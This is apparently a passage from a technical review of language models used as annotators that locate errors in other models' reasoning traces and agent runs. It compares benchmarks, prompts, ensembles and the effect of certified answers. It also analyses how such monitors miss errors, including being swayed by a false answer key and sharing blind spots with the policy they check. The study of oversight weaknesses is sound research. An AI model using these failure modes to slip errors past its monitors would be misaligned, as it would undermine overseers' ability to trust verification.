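Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, did about as well as o1-mini on the easier problems, even with the advantage of a reference solution. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested it as an annotator on 200 ProcessBench traces, half from the grade-school problems and half from MATH. It identified the first wrong step in 85 of 100 erroneous traces and correctly marked 97 of 100 clean ones as error-free. On the same two sources, o1-mini averaged 86.2% on erroneous traces and 96.5% on clean ones.

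Sampling error could hide a modest improvement, because 85 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%. The reference labels probably also lower the score. In nine of the 15 traces that Opus 5.5 got wrong, its answer was only one step away from the label, and the first three experts had agreed on the step in only about 60% to 67% of erroneous traces from these sources. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible readings or errors in the labels. The easier half of ProcessBench can still be used to identify a bad annotator, but it is no longer much help in deciding which of two good ones is better.

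Theron also labelled 30 of the study's own traces by hand, without seeing Opus 5.5's verdicts, and marked the same step as the model in 28. All 30 traces came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ended in a wrong answer, so this is evidence about fairly obvious errors.

### Passing nearly everything and flagging nearly everything

Poor annotators usually either pass nearly every trace or flag nearly every trace, and ProcessBench has clear examples of both. The table gives results on its 1,000 Omni-MATH traces, 759 of which contain an error. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one assumes that the same rates would hold if only 10% of the traces contained an error.

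| Annotator | Right step, erroneous traces | Clean traces passed | F1 | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy if 10% had errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 1.8 | 24.4% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 90.5% | 43.0 | 43.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 | 50.1% | 63.6% |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 | 78.9% | 90.0% |

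Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed nearly every trace and Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly every trace, yet their overall accuracy differs by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. In a collection where errors are rare, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would score 88.6%, almost level with o1-mini and far above GPT-4o, while finding fewer than one error in a hundred. An annotator's 89% agreement with experts on a sample of mostly correct traces therefore doesn't show that it can find errors.

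Scoring only erroneous traces favours models that always report an error. The 8-billion-parameter Llama beats the 70-billion one in the first column because a model that always names a step will often name the right one in a solution with eight or nine steps. Only the clean traces show that the smaller model is useless, since it gave the right answer on less than 1% of them. Recall, which here means the same as sensitivity, has the same weakness.

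Both models have an F1 score near zero, which shows that they are bad at the task but not which way they fail. The difference matters to anyone using the labels, because an annotator that passes everything makes a policy look nearly perfect, while one that flags everything makes it look hopeless. Reporting the two component rates would be more useful than reporting only F1 and would take no more space.

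### Olympiad proofs

The traces in Hard2Verify are harder to check because stronger models wrote them and most of the problems ask for a proof. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues asked 29 annotators directly for the first wrong step. The table shows eight of them, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro given earlier came from a different prompt, which asked for a verdict on every step. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary mean of the two rates whose harmonic mean is F1.

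| Annotator | Right step, of 158 erroneous traces | Passed, of 42 clean traces | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 | 33 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78 | 33 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 39 | 67.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 22 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63 | 22 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 34 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 39 | 52.4 | 21.3 |
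| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 41 | 49.4 | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Its ability to find errors was already falling across the four ProcessBench sources, where it named the right step in 72.5%, 43.3%, 31.0% and 28.2% of erroneous traces, from the easiest source to the hardest. On Hard2Verify it did so in 1.3%. It accepted at least 90% of the clean traces on all five sets of problems. As the problems got harder, the model missed more errors, until it was accepting almost every trace.

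Most of the weaker models in the study behaved this way. Pandit and colleagues ranked the general-purpose models by F1. Lower-ranked models accepted a slightly larger share of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they caught fell towards zero. The ranking roughly followed how well the models could solve such problems themselves, which suggests that a model needs some of that ability to judge another model's steps.

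Balanced accuracy penalises this failure too lightly when the task is localisation, because an annotator that always answers "no error" still scores 50. GPT-4.1 therefore scores level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini located 83 errors and GPT-4.1 only 19. The figures for clean traces are also imprecise, because there are only 42 such traces. GPT-5 passed 33 of them, which is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 88%.

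Process reward models did no better. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Some of these models failed because they flagged too many traces. Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 95.9% of the erroneous traces but also 82% of the error-free ones, and it identified the right step in only 5.5% of the erroneous traces.

Two errors that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted show what annotators overlook in proofs. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as the same polynomial and concluded that their coefficients had to match. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Neither trace contains a wrong calculation at the faulty step, so the annotator has to check whether the argument covers everything it claims to cover.

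In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether whole Olympiad proofs were correct, without asking them to locate errors. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the gap between the small and frontier models came from accepting flawed proofs, which the small models did 13.3 percentage points more often on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

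In the transcripts of gpt-oss-120B, Naik and colleagues found two recurring reasons why the model accepted faulty proofs. Sometimes it repeated a faulty inference word for word and endorsed it. At other times it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself and then passed the proof as if the author had written it. Filling such gaps would be useful in a collaborator, but it makes an annotator too lenient where proofs tend to fail. A strict prompt could push the models into rejecting correct proofs instead, so neither leniency nor excessive strictness is a fixed property of a model.

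These scores measure only whether a model detects an error, so they are not comparable with those in the Hard2Verify table. When prompted for a verdict on every step, GPT-5 flagged 148 of the 158 erroneous traces in Hard2Verify, but the first step it marked was the actual first error in only about 107 of them.

### Physics without the answer

In the main test by Yeadon and colleagues, the annotators saw the physics problem and the numbered trace but not the correct answer, much like someone monitoring a model on questions nobody has solved. Of the 237 traces, 107 (45%) contained an error. Here balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so it measures only detection. Each annotator also gave its confidence that the trace contained an error. The AUC in the last column is the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous trace got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen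 clean one, and 0.5 is chance.

| Annotator | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
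| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.473 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged almost everything, and its flags say almost nothing. About 46% of the traces it flagged were erroneous, compared with 45% of all traces. Qwen2.5-72B leans the other way and passes 70% of the traces, but it is hardly better at telling good from bad. The AUC helps to separate poor judgement from a badly placed threshold. DeepSeek's is below chance, so demanding higher confidence before accepting a flag would not rescue it. Kimi K3 missed 61% of the errors, but its AUC of 0.702 suggests that it had doubts about some of the traces it passed, and a lower threshold would catch more of them. (To save money, the researchers ran Kimi K3 with little reasoning, so its figures probably understate what it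 can do.)

The choice between the top two models depends on how common errors are and how much harm a false alarm does. Among 1,000 traces of which 100 are erroneous, Fable 5 would flag about 73 of the erroneous traces and 35 clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag four more erroneous traces, but also about 160 clean ones.

Gemini's 44.7% is also almost exactly the true share of erroneous traces, because it missed about 25 errors and wrongly flagged about as many clean traces. If only 10% of the traces had errors, the same annotator would flag about 24%. Getting the total right on one set of traces is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are right, or that the total will be right on the next set.

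Localisation was much worse than detection. Yeadon and colleagues divided the annotators' verdicts on the erroneous traces into four outcomes:

| Where the flag fell | Share of verdicts on erroneous traces |
|---|---|
| Before the first error (early) | 14.7% |
| On the first error (exact) | 26.1% |
| After the first error (late) | 20.9% |
| No flag (missed) | 38.3% |

When an annotator did flag an erroneous trace, it named the right step about 42% of the time. Late flags may still point to a real problem, such as a consequence of the first error or a second, independent error. Early flags, which make up almost a quarter of all flags on erroneous traces, are more clearly wrong because they mark a step that the reference standard accepts. They still count as successes in the sensitivity figure because the trace contains a later error, so an annotator's sensitivity on these traces overstates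 how often it has found a real error.

Based on Yeadon and colleagues' figures for each type of error, the annotators flagged on average about 52% of the 24 traces that reach the correct answer despite an error, compared with 62% of all erroneous traces. They did best on the two traces with no valid argument for their answer (87.5%) and worst on false side remarks and errors later corrected in the trace (about 45% each). This ordering is desirable, but two traces are too few to establish it.

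### Injected errors and natural errors

All of the traces so far contain mistakes that models made on their own. Such mistakes are expensive to label, so some researchers instead insert an error into a correct solution, so they already know where it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* this way, using GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions from the data of Lightman and colleagues. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps, in nine categories. Some categories cover false statements or missing conditions, but others cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, which many labelling guides would not count as errors. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes correct, so a noticeable share of the labels may be wrong.

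Here too, models fail both by accepting wrong steps and by rejecting correct ones. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B caught 79.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 30.1% of the correct ones. When GPT-4o judged errors it had written itself, it accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and caught 58.2% of the wrong ones.

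Such scores may not carry over to natural errors. GPT-4o wrote the injected errors on purpose, whereas a natural error got past the model that made it, so an annotator that shares that model's false beliefs is more likely to miss it. Editing can also leave clues. If someone put the false cosine identity into a correct solution of math-22 but left the final answer at 152, an annotator could find the error from the mismatch alone. However, one category of injected errors consists of subtly altered statements that look right, and these may be harder to spot than an ordinary slip.

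Song and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had seven process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, then compared the results with the models' scores on injected errors. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd-7B scored lowest on injected errors (47.0), yet it chose correct answers slightly more often (74.3%) than the highest scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.4%). This evidence is weak because all seven models chose correct answers at similar rates, between 72.7% and 75.1%, and choosing a solution with the right answer is a different task from finding a wrong step. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same annotators on injected and natural errors in problems of matched difficulty. Until then, natural errors are the safer basis for estimating an annotator's sensitivity,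 and injected errors are most useful for finding out which kinds of error it misses.

### Long chains of thought

The traces in most of these benchmarks are tidy solutions of five to fifteen steps. Reasoning models write much longer ones, in which a step may depend on an assumption from several pages earlier. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined such traces by Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. In one, Qwen3-8B split a puzzle into two cases at step 66 and contradicted the first case's assumption at step 90. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly abandoned the case.

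Four human reviewers judged the steps that various methods had flagged as unsupported, meaning that they did not follow from what the trace had established. The reviewers confirmed 9% of the reward model's flags, and the reward model had found 9% of all the unsupported steps they confirmed. The figures for ARBOR were 78% and 80%. ARBOR uses a language model only to translate each step into a standard form. An ordinary program then records what the trace has established and checks each new step against that record and the rules of the puzzle.

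The comparison favours ARBOR in several ways. The researchers set the reward model's threshold so that it flagged as much text as ARBOR did, which may have made it flag steps it rated as likely correct. They counted a step as missed only if at least one of the methods had found it. The puzzles have fixed rules that a program can apply, unlike most mathematics and physics written in prose. The reward model is also small, and a frontier model might do far better on the same traces. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that an annotator that judges a step by its immediate surroundings cannot detect many of the errors in long traces.

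### Runs by AI agents

Agents' runs are also long. Qi and colleagues gave seven models from 2025 and 2026 complete records of failed runs and asked them to identify the step that caused each failure. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows the range of their scores on four sets of runs. Two of the sets come from Who&When, an earlier benchmark of failures in systems where several agents work together.

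| Runs | Average steps | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 8.7 | 28.6% | 46.8% |
| Customer service | 29.3 | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 51.6 | 12.1% | 27.6% |
| Coding | 119.7 | 7.0% | 17.4% |

The best score on the coding runs was 15 correct out of 86. Pairs of human annotators chose the same step in two thirds of those runs, so unclear labels can explain only part of the failure. Length evidently makes the task harder, and Qi and colleagues found the same trend when they grouped runs from two older benchmarks by length. Other factors matter too, since the models did better on 29-step customer-service runs than on nine-step Who&When runs. The customer-service agents work under explicit written rules, and a broken rule may be easier to spot than a bad decision.

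Breaking the task into parts improved accuracy slightly. The researchers' own system, TRAJDEBUG, first collects steps that conflict with an instruction or observation it can quote. It then checks whether the agent later repaired each mistake, and finally chooses the one that caused the failure. It found the right step in 24.4% of the coding runs. Averaged over seven sets of runs, it scored 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that answered directly.

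All of these runs had failed, and the annotators knew it. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would blame a step in a successful run. Anyone who wants to monitor agents as they work, before the outcome is known, would have to measure specificity separately on successful runs.

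## Choosing the annotator's prompt, information and computing effort

A model's accuracy as an annotator also depends on how researchers word the prompt, how much of the trace they show the model, whether they give it the correct answer, and how much computing they let it use. Few of these choices help every model, so researchers need to test a set-up again when the annotator or the kind of trace changes.

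### Asking for the first error or for a label on every step

ProcessBench uses a direct prompt, which *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints. The prompt tells the annotator to critique the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the earliest error. The main alternative is to ask for a verdict on every step and take the first "incorrect" as the answer.

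Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts on 23 models and found that asking for every step raised the F1 score of 12 and lowered that of 11. They suggest that labelling each step makes models inspect the reasoning more closely, which helps capable models and can hurt weaker ones. The table shows six of the models, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Each cell gives the result for the direct prompt first, then the every-step prompt.

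| Annotator | Right step, of 158 erroneous traces | Passed, of 42 clean traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 → 107 | 33 → 36 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 81 | 22 → 34 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63 → 67 | 22 → 38 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| o4-mini | 66 → 58 | 39 → 41 | 57.6 → 53.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 48 → 32 | 37 → 41 | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 → 10 | 39 → 41 | 21.3 → 11.9 |

With the every-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points by passing 12 more clean traces, without locating any more errors. By the same calculation, 19 of the 23 models passed more clean traces with this prompt, but only 10 located more first errors. The prompt seems mainly to have made annotators more lenient, which helped models that had been raising many false alarms and hurt models like Seed-OSS-36B that already missed most errors. An annotator's rates of false alarms and missed errors under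 the direct prompt are therefore a reasonable guide to whether the every-step prompt is worth trying.

Checking step by step can make a model too strict rather than lenient, depending on the prompt's wording. Naik and colleagues gave six models three published grading prompts, one of which requires a strict check of each step. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs.

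### Showing the whole trace or one step at a time

An annotator that monitors a model while it works cannot see later steps. Yeadon and colleagues simulated this by showing each of their eight annotators the problem and the trace up to one step, asking whether that step introduced the first error, and repeating this for every step. Mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614 and exact localisation from 0.261 to 0.196, while the share of erroneous traces that the annotators missed rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. Judging each step separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. Fable 5 flagged only 3.3% of clean traces, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82%.

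Later steps help because they can expose an error that looked harmless when it first appeared. Someone who overlooks the false identity in step 2 of math-22 may still notice at step 4 that cos 28° is positive while cos 568° is negative, and look back for the cause. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* puts this formally by applying two tests to each step:

- Do the problem and the earlier steps support it?
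- Is it a valid basis for the next step?

An annotator that reads only forwards can apply only the first test. The paper proves that two traces can give identical results on that test and still differ in where a problem first becomes detectable. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and does not show which step is at fault. If step 6 does not follow from step 5, either could be wrong. The paper's system therefore lists several candidate steps and compares them before choosing one.

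The experiment by Yeadon and colleagues both hid the later steps and split the work into many small decisions, so it cannot show which change hurt performance. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports a test that separates the two. GPT-5.4 mini judged each step of the Hard2Verify traces in its own call. When every call included the full solution, the model flagged fewer steps and a larger share of its flags were right, but it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as a single call on the whole trace. When a call included only the problem and one step, the model found fewer errors and raised more false alarms. Hiding the context is therefore harmful, while splitting the work mostly leads to fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The annotator should see the whole trace unless it has to act before the trace is finished.

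### Longer reasoning and repeated runs

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Raising it from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's F1 score on the step labels of Hard2Verify from 61.5 to 74.6, and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its score at low effort.

Pandit and colleagues also tried using the extra computing for repeated runs. They ran gpt-oss-20B 32 times on each trace at low effort, drew between 4 and 16 of the runs at random, and took the majority label for each step. The score hardly changed. They attribute this to the need to check steps in order, which they say makes thinking more about each step more useful than making several rushed judgements.

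Another possible reason is that majority voting catches more of the easier errors but fewer of the harder ones. Suppose an annotator catches each of the easier half of errors in 70% of its runs and each of the harder half in only 30%. A single run catches 50% of all errors on average. A majority vote over nine runs catches about 90% of the easier errors but only about 10% of the harder ones, so the average is still 50%.

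If we instead reject a trace when *any* run flags it, nine runs would catch 98% of the errors in the same example, but they would also raise more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 3% of clean traces, the nine runs will together reject 24% of them.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* tested both rules on 300 olympiad proofs. Majority voting made almost no difference, while rejecting a proof if any run flagged an error steadily improved the F1 score as the number of runs grew. The researchers then developed a version that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 proofs, this raised sensitivity from about 66% to 82% and lowered specificity from 92% to 85%.

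Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had accepted. In nine, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed, and in another nine it had found a minor one. Only two of its objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rule is therefore much safer with a strong annotator.

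Repeated checks under this rule also improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy more per token than longer reasoning did. This is compatible with the result from Pandit and colleagues, who combined their runs by majority vote. Neither study shows that rejecting on any flag helps locate the first error. If runs flag different steps, taking the earliest lets one false alarm override a correct flag on a later step.

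### Using different prompts

Naik and colleagues found many more errors with repeated calls by changing the prompt between them. They had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120B to the right error in 140 flawed proofs. It produced 12 prompts, and for 137 of the proofs at least one of them led the model to the right error. The strictest prompt found only 108 errors by itself. Because the model tends to fill gaps in a proof, one prompt tells it to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair requires a real change.

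These prompts were too strict to use alone, since some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. A second search produced a more balanced set of 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a specialised prompt, for example to check whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks or whether the conditions of each theorem hold. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

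This ensemble raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. It also made them more consistent. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%. The researchers had tuned the ensemble only on gpt-oss-120B, so the gains in other models are unlikely to be just overfitting.

Unlike the majority votes of Pandit and colleagues, the ensemble rejects a proof if as few as five of its 12 calls reject it, and the calls check for different faults. If a general prompt almost never leads a model to test a lemma against a counterexample, running it 12 times will not help much, but a prompt that asks for counterexamples might. The variety seems to matter more than the threshold, because the ensemble still did better when Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and picked the most favourable threshold afterwards. Merging all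 the instructions into one long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt.

The ensemble can also substitute for longer reasoning. Small models using it without extra reasoning effort generally did better than the same models with one prompt and high effort, except for gpt-oss-120B on balanced accuracy. Combining the ensemble with high effort improved results further. All of these results are for verdicts on whole proofs, so an ensemble meant to locate errors would need its own test.

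### Supplying the correct answer

Some researchers show the annotator the correct answer and others do not. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the answer and a reference derivation. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6-Astra located errors from only the problem and the trace. With a prompt in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), the annotator receives the correct answer, is told that the trace got it wrong, and has to find only the first mistaken step. The annotator therefore doesn't have to decide whether the trace contains an error, but the prompt cannot be used on traces with a correct answer.

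Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving annotators the correct answer improves their marking, using eight annotators on the same 237 physics traces. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 when the prompt included the correct answer but described it as unverified, and 0.796 when the prompt certified it as correct. This last prompt also included a warning that faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. Exact localisation rose less, from 0.261 to 0.379.

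Much of this improvement could come from comparing a trace's final answer with the certified one. A program that flagged every trace where the two differed would score 0.888 on this dataset without reading any of the reasoning. It would catch all 83 traces with a wrong answer but miss the 24 that reach the right answer despite an error.

The annotators' results follow the same pattern. When given the certified answer, they flagged far more of the wrong-answer traces. Even Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest annotators without the answer, caught 96.2%, close to Fable 5's 98.8%. On the 24 right-answer traces with an error, the share they flagged fell by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the change, −19.6 to +3.0). This is no evidence of improvement, but there are too few traces to establish a decline.

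These are different traces, and the errors in one group may be harder to find. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the annotators, keeping each trace fixed and changing only the answer that the prompt certified. In one condition, the trace had a wrong answer and the prompt certified that answer. In the other, the trace was clean and the prompt certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

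| Traces | Change in the certified answer | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None → correct answer | +0.299 |
| Right answer, with an error | None → correct answer | −0.083 |
| Wrong answer | Correct answer → the trace's own wrong answer | −0.659 |
| Wrong answer | None → the trace's own wrong answer | −0.389 |
| Clean | Correct answer → another model's wrong answer | +0.580 |

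Annotators did worse with a false certificate that matched the trace than with no answer. The certificate even made them pass errors they had already found. In 177 cases, an annotator had named the exact step containing the error without seeing any answer. Annotators passed only two of these traces when given the correct answer, but 98 when given the matching false one. Strong annotators were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces without an answer and 19.2% with the false certificate.

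On the clean traces, the conflicting certificate led to 199 new flags, and 165 of them (82.9%) were on a step before the conclusion. By the reference labels, these annotators were marking sound steps as wrong. The output format may have encouraged this, since it required a step number with every flag.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational to trust a reliable answer. In their data, 45% of all traces contained an error, but only 16% of those with a correct answer did. An annotator that learns that the answer is correct should therefore become less suspicious, and in the second experiment the researchers had given it false information. This defence is weaker for the 98 errors that annotators had located and then passed, because a false step is false regardless of the answer key. Answer keys are sometimes wrong, as some were for the physics questions. If a policy makes the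 same mistake as the key, the annotator receives false information, as it did in the experiment.

When the annotator is given the certified answer, a single score mixes its ability to check reasoning with its ability to compare final answers, whether or not its trust in the certified answer is justified. An evaluation of how well a model checks reasoning should therefore include results without the answer, report right-answer and wrong-answer traces separately, and show how well the model locates errors as well as how well it detects them. Swapping the certified answer on a few traces takes little effort and measures how much the annotator relies on it.

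Knowing the answer may not help much with localisation itself. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models 600 items from PRMBench, the benchmark of injected errors, with and without the correct answer. Accuracy on the first error changed by no more than 0.01 for any model. Localisation improved in the physics traces, but the share of verdicts on erroneous traces that flagged a step after the first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. This is consistent with an annotator that knows the conclusion is wrong, works backwards from it and stops before reaching the first error. A full derivation might help more than a bare answer because it has intermediate results to compare, but neither study tested that.

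### Rewriting a proof into separate modules

Judging isolated steps works badly because a step often depends on assumptions made elsewhere. Pseudo-formalization tries to solve this by having a model rewrite the proof first. Each module of the new version states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, all in ordinary language. The modules also record which earlier results they use, and circular references are not allowed. The procedure has four stages:

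1. A model rewrites the proof without repairing it. A further check compares each module with the original and sends unfaithful ones back.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the premises and any earlier results that the module uses, and assumes that those results are correct.
3. Another call reviews the objections, discards trivial ones and those caused by the rewriting, and matches the rest to steps of the original.
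4. The whole process runs several times, and the system flags a step if any run flags it.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the rewritten module put the earlier result beside the argument that misused it, and the annotator caught the error.

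With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, pseudo-formalization and an ordinary every-step prompt both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. It also did better on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, though both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors identified by referees, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors in one run with GPT-5.5, at about the same precision as the ordinary prompt, which found 54%, or only about three fewer errors.

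The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each one added. Rewriting alone, followed by a single check of the whole proof, still beat the ordinary prompt. Accepting every objection from the module checks without the stage 3 review did worse than the ordinary prompt, so that review is essential. The check for faithfulness helped only slightly, and dropping it would cut the cost by about a quarter.

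Pseudo-formalization seems most useful for long proofs in which distant parts depend on each other. It takes a lot of computation, because a Hard2Verify solution yields about ten modules and each needs its own call in every run. The researchers tested it only on mathematics. Their step scores count every wrong step, so the scores do not measure how often the method finds the first error.

### Fixing the set-up before labelling begins

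Theron's study is a useful example of testing a set-up in advance. Before using Claude Opus 5.5 on 3,873 traces, Theron required it to locate at least 60% of the errors in a sample from ProcessBench. Opus 5.5 marked errors in 2,017 of the traces that the study kept, and 231 of these had reached the correct answer. The later hand check of 30 traces left out this group because it covered only traces with a wrong answer.

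In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of 48 errors that GPT-6-Astra had located. Checking only flagged errors cannot reveal the ones that the annotator missed, and the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

The following procedure avoids these problems:

1. Collect traces from the policy under study and have experts label them. Include clean traces, wrong-answer traces and, as far as possible, right-answer traces with an error. About 100 erroneous traces give a sensitivity estimate accurate to within roughly ten percentage points.
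2. Set half of the traces aside. Keep all traces on the same problem in the same half, so that the final test uses new problems.
3. Use the other half to compare prompts, reasoning effort, and the number of runs and rule for combining them. For each set-up, record sensitivity, specificity, exact localisation and cost. If the annotator sees the correct answer, also test it without the answer and with a false one.
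4. Choose the set-up with the best detection or the best localisation, depending on what the labels are for. Write down the prompt, the model version and all settings, along with the lowest rates that would be acceptable.
5. Run the chosen set-up once on the traces set aside, and report those results. The scores from step 3 are too optimistic for the winner. If ten set-ups all had a true sensitivity of 60% and each faced a different 100 erroneous traces, the best would score about 67% by luck.
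6. If the set-up falls short, change it and test it on newly labelled traces. Repeated attempts on the same held-out traces would bring back the optimism that step 5 removes.

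## Testing whether the annotator misses the policy's own errors

An annotator can pass a held-out test on one policy's traces and still do badly on another's, because policies make different kinds of mistakes. Han (2026) therefore argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that an annotator's miss rate must be measured on the policy's own errors, not on invented errors or another model's. That rate shows how large the problem is but not its cause, which determines the remedy. Switching to an annotator from another developer helps if the old one shares a false belief with the policy, but does little if the errors are hard for every model to spot.

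### Three reasons for missing an error

Some errors are hard for every annotator to spot, such as a missing premise, which leaves no false sentence to mark. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that human readers and all the models tested found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented fact.

An annotator may also rely on the same false claim as the policy, such as the incorrect cosine identity in math-22. It will then miss that error whichever model wrote it, and may even flag a correct solution that uses the true identity.

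Or the annotator may be lenient towards familiar text. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to their own writing and that of closely related models. If this makes the annotator less critical, it will miss errors it would have caught in another model's wording.

These causes predict different results when several annotators read the same traces:

| Cause | Other annotators, same trace | Same annotator, same mistake in another policy's trace | Same annotator, correct steps by the same policy |
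|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle error | Also miss it | Misses it | Treats them normally |
| Shared false belief | Catch it, unless they share the belief | Misses it | Treats them normally |
| Familiar text | Catch it more often | Catches it more often | Passes them more readily |

Comparing models cannot distinguish a false belief they all share from a subtle error, because both give the same results. In either case, only the reference labels show that there was an error.

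### Measuring how often two models make the same mistake

The simplest evidence of shared beliefs comes from having both models solve the same problems. In this illustrative example, an annotator and a policy each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options:

| | Policy right | Policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 550 | 250 |
| Annotator wrong | 50 | 150 |

Suppose the two models choose the same wrong option on 90 of the 150 questions that both get wrong. Their *agreement when both are wrong* is then 90/150, or 60%. If the three wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, they would agree by chance on 33% of these questions.

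The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, in which a one marks a wrong answer. Write *n*₁₁ for the number of questions both models get wrong, *n*₀₀ for those both get right, and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ for those only one gets wrong. Then

φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √[(*n*₁₁ + *n*₁₀)(*n*₀₁ + *n*₀₀)(*n*₁₁ + *n*₀₁)(*n*₁₀ + *n*₀₀)]

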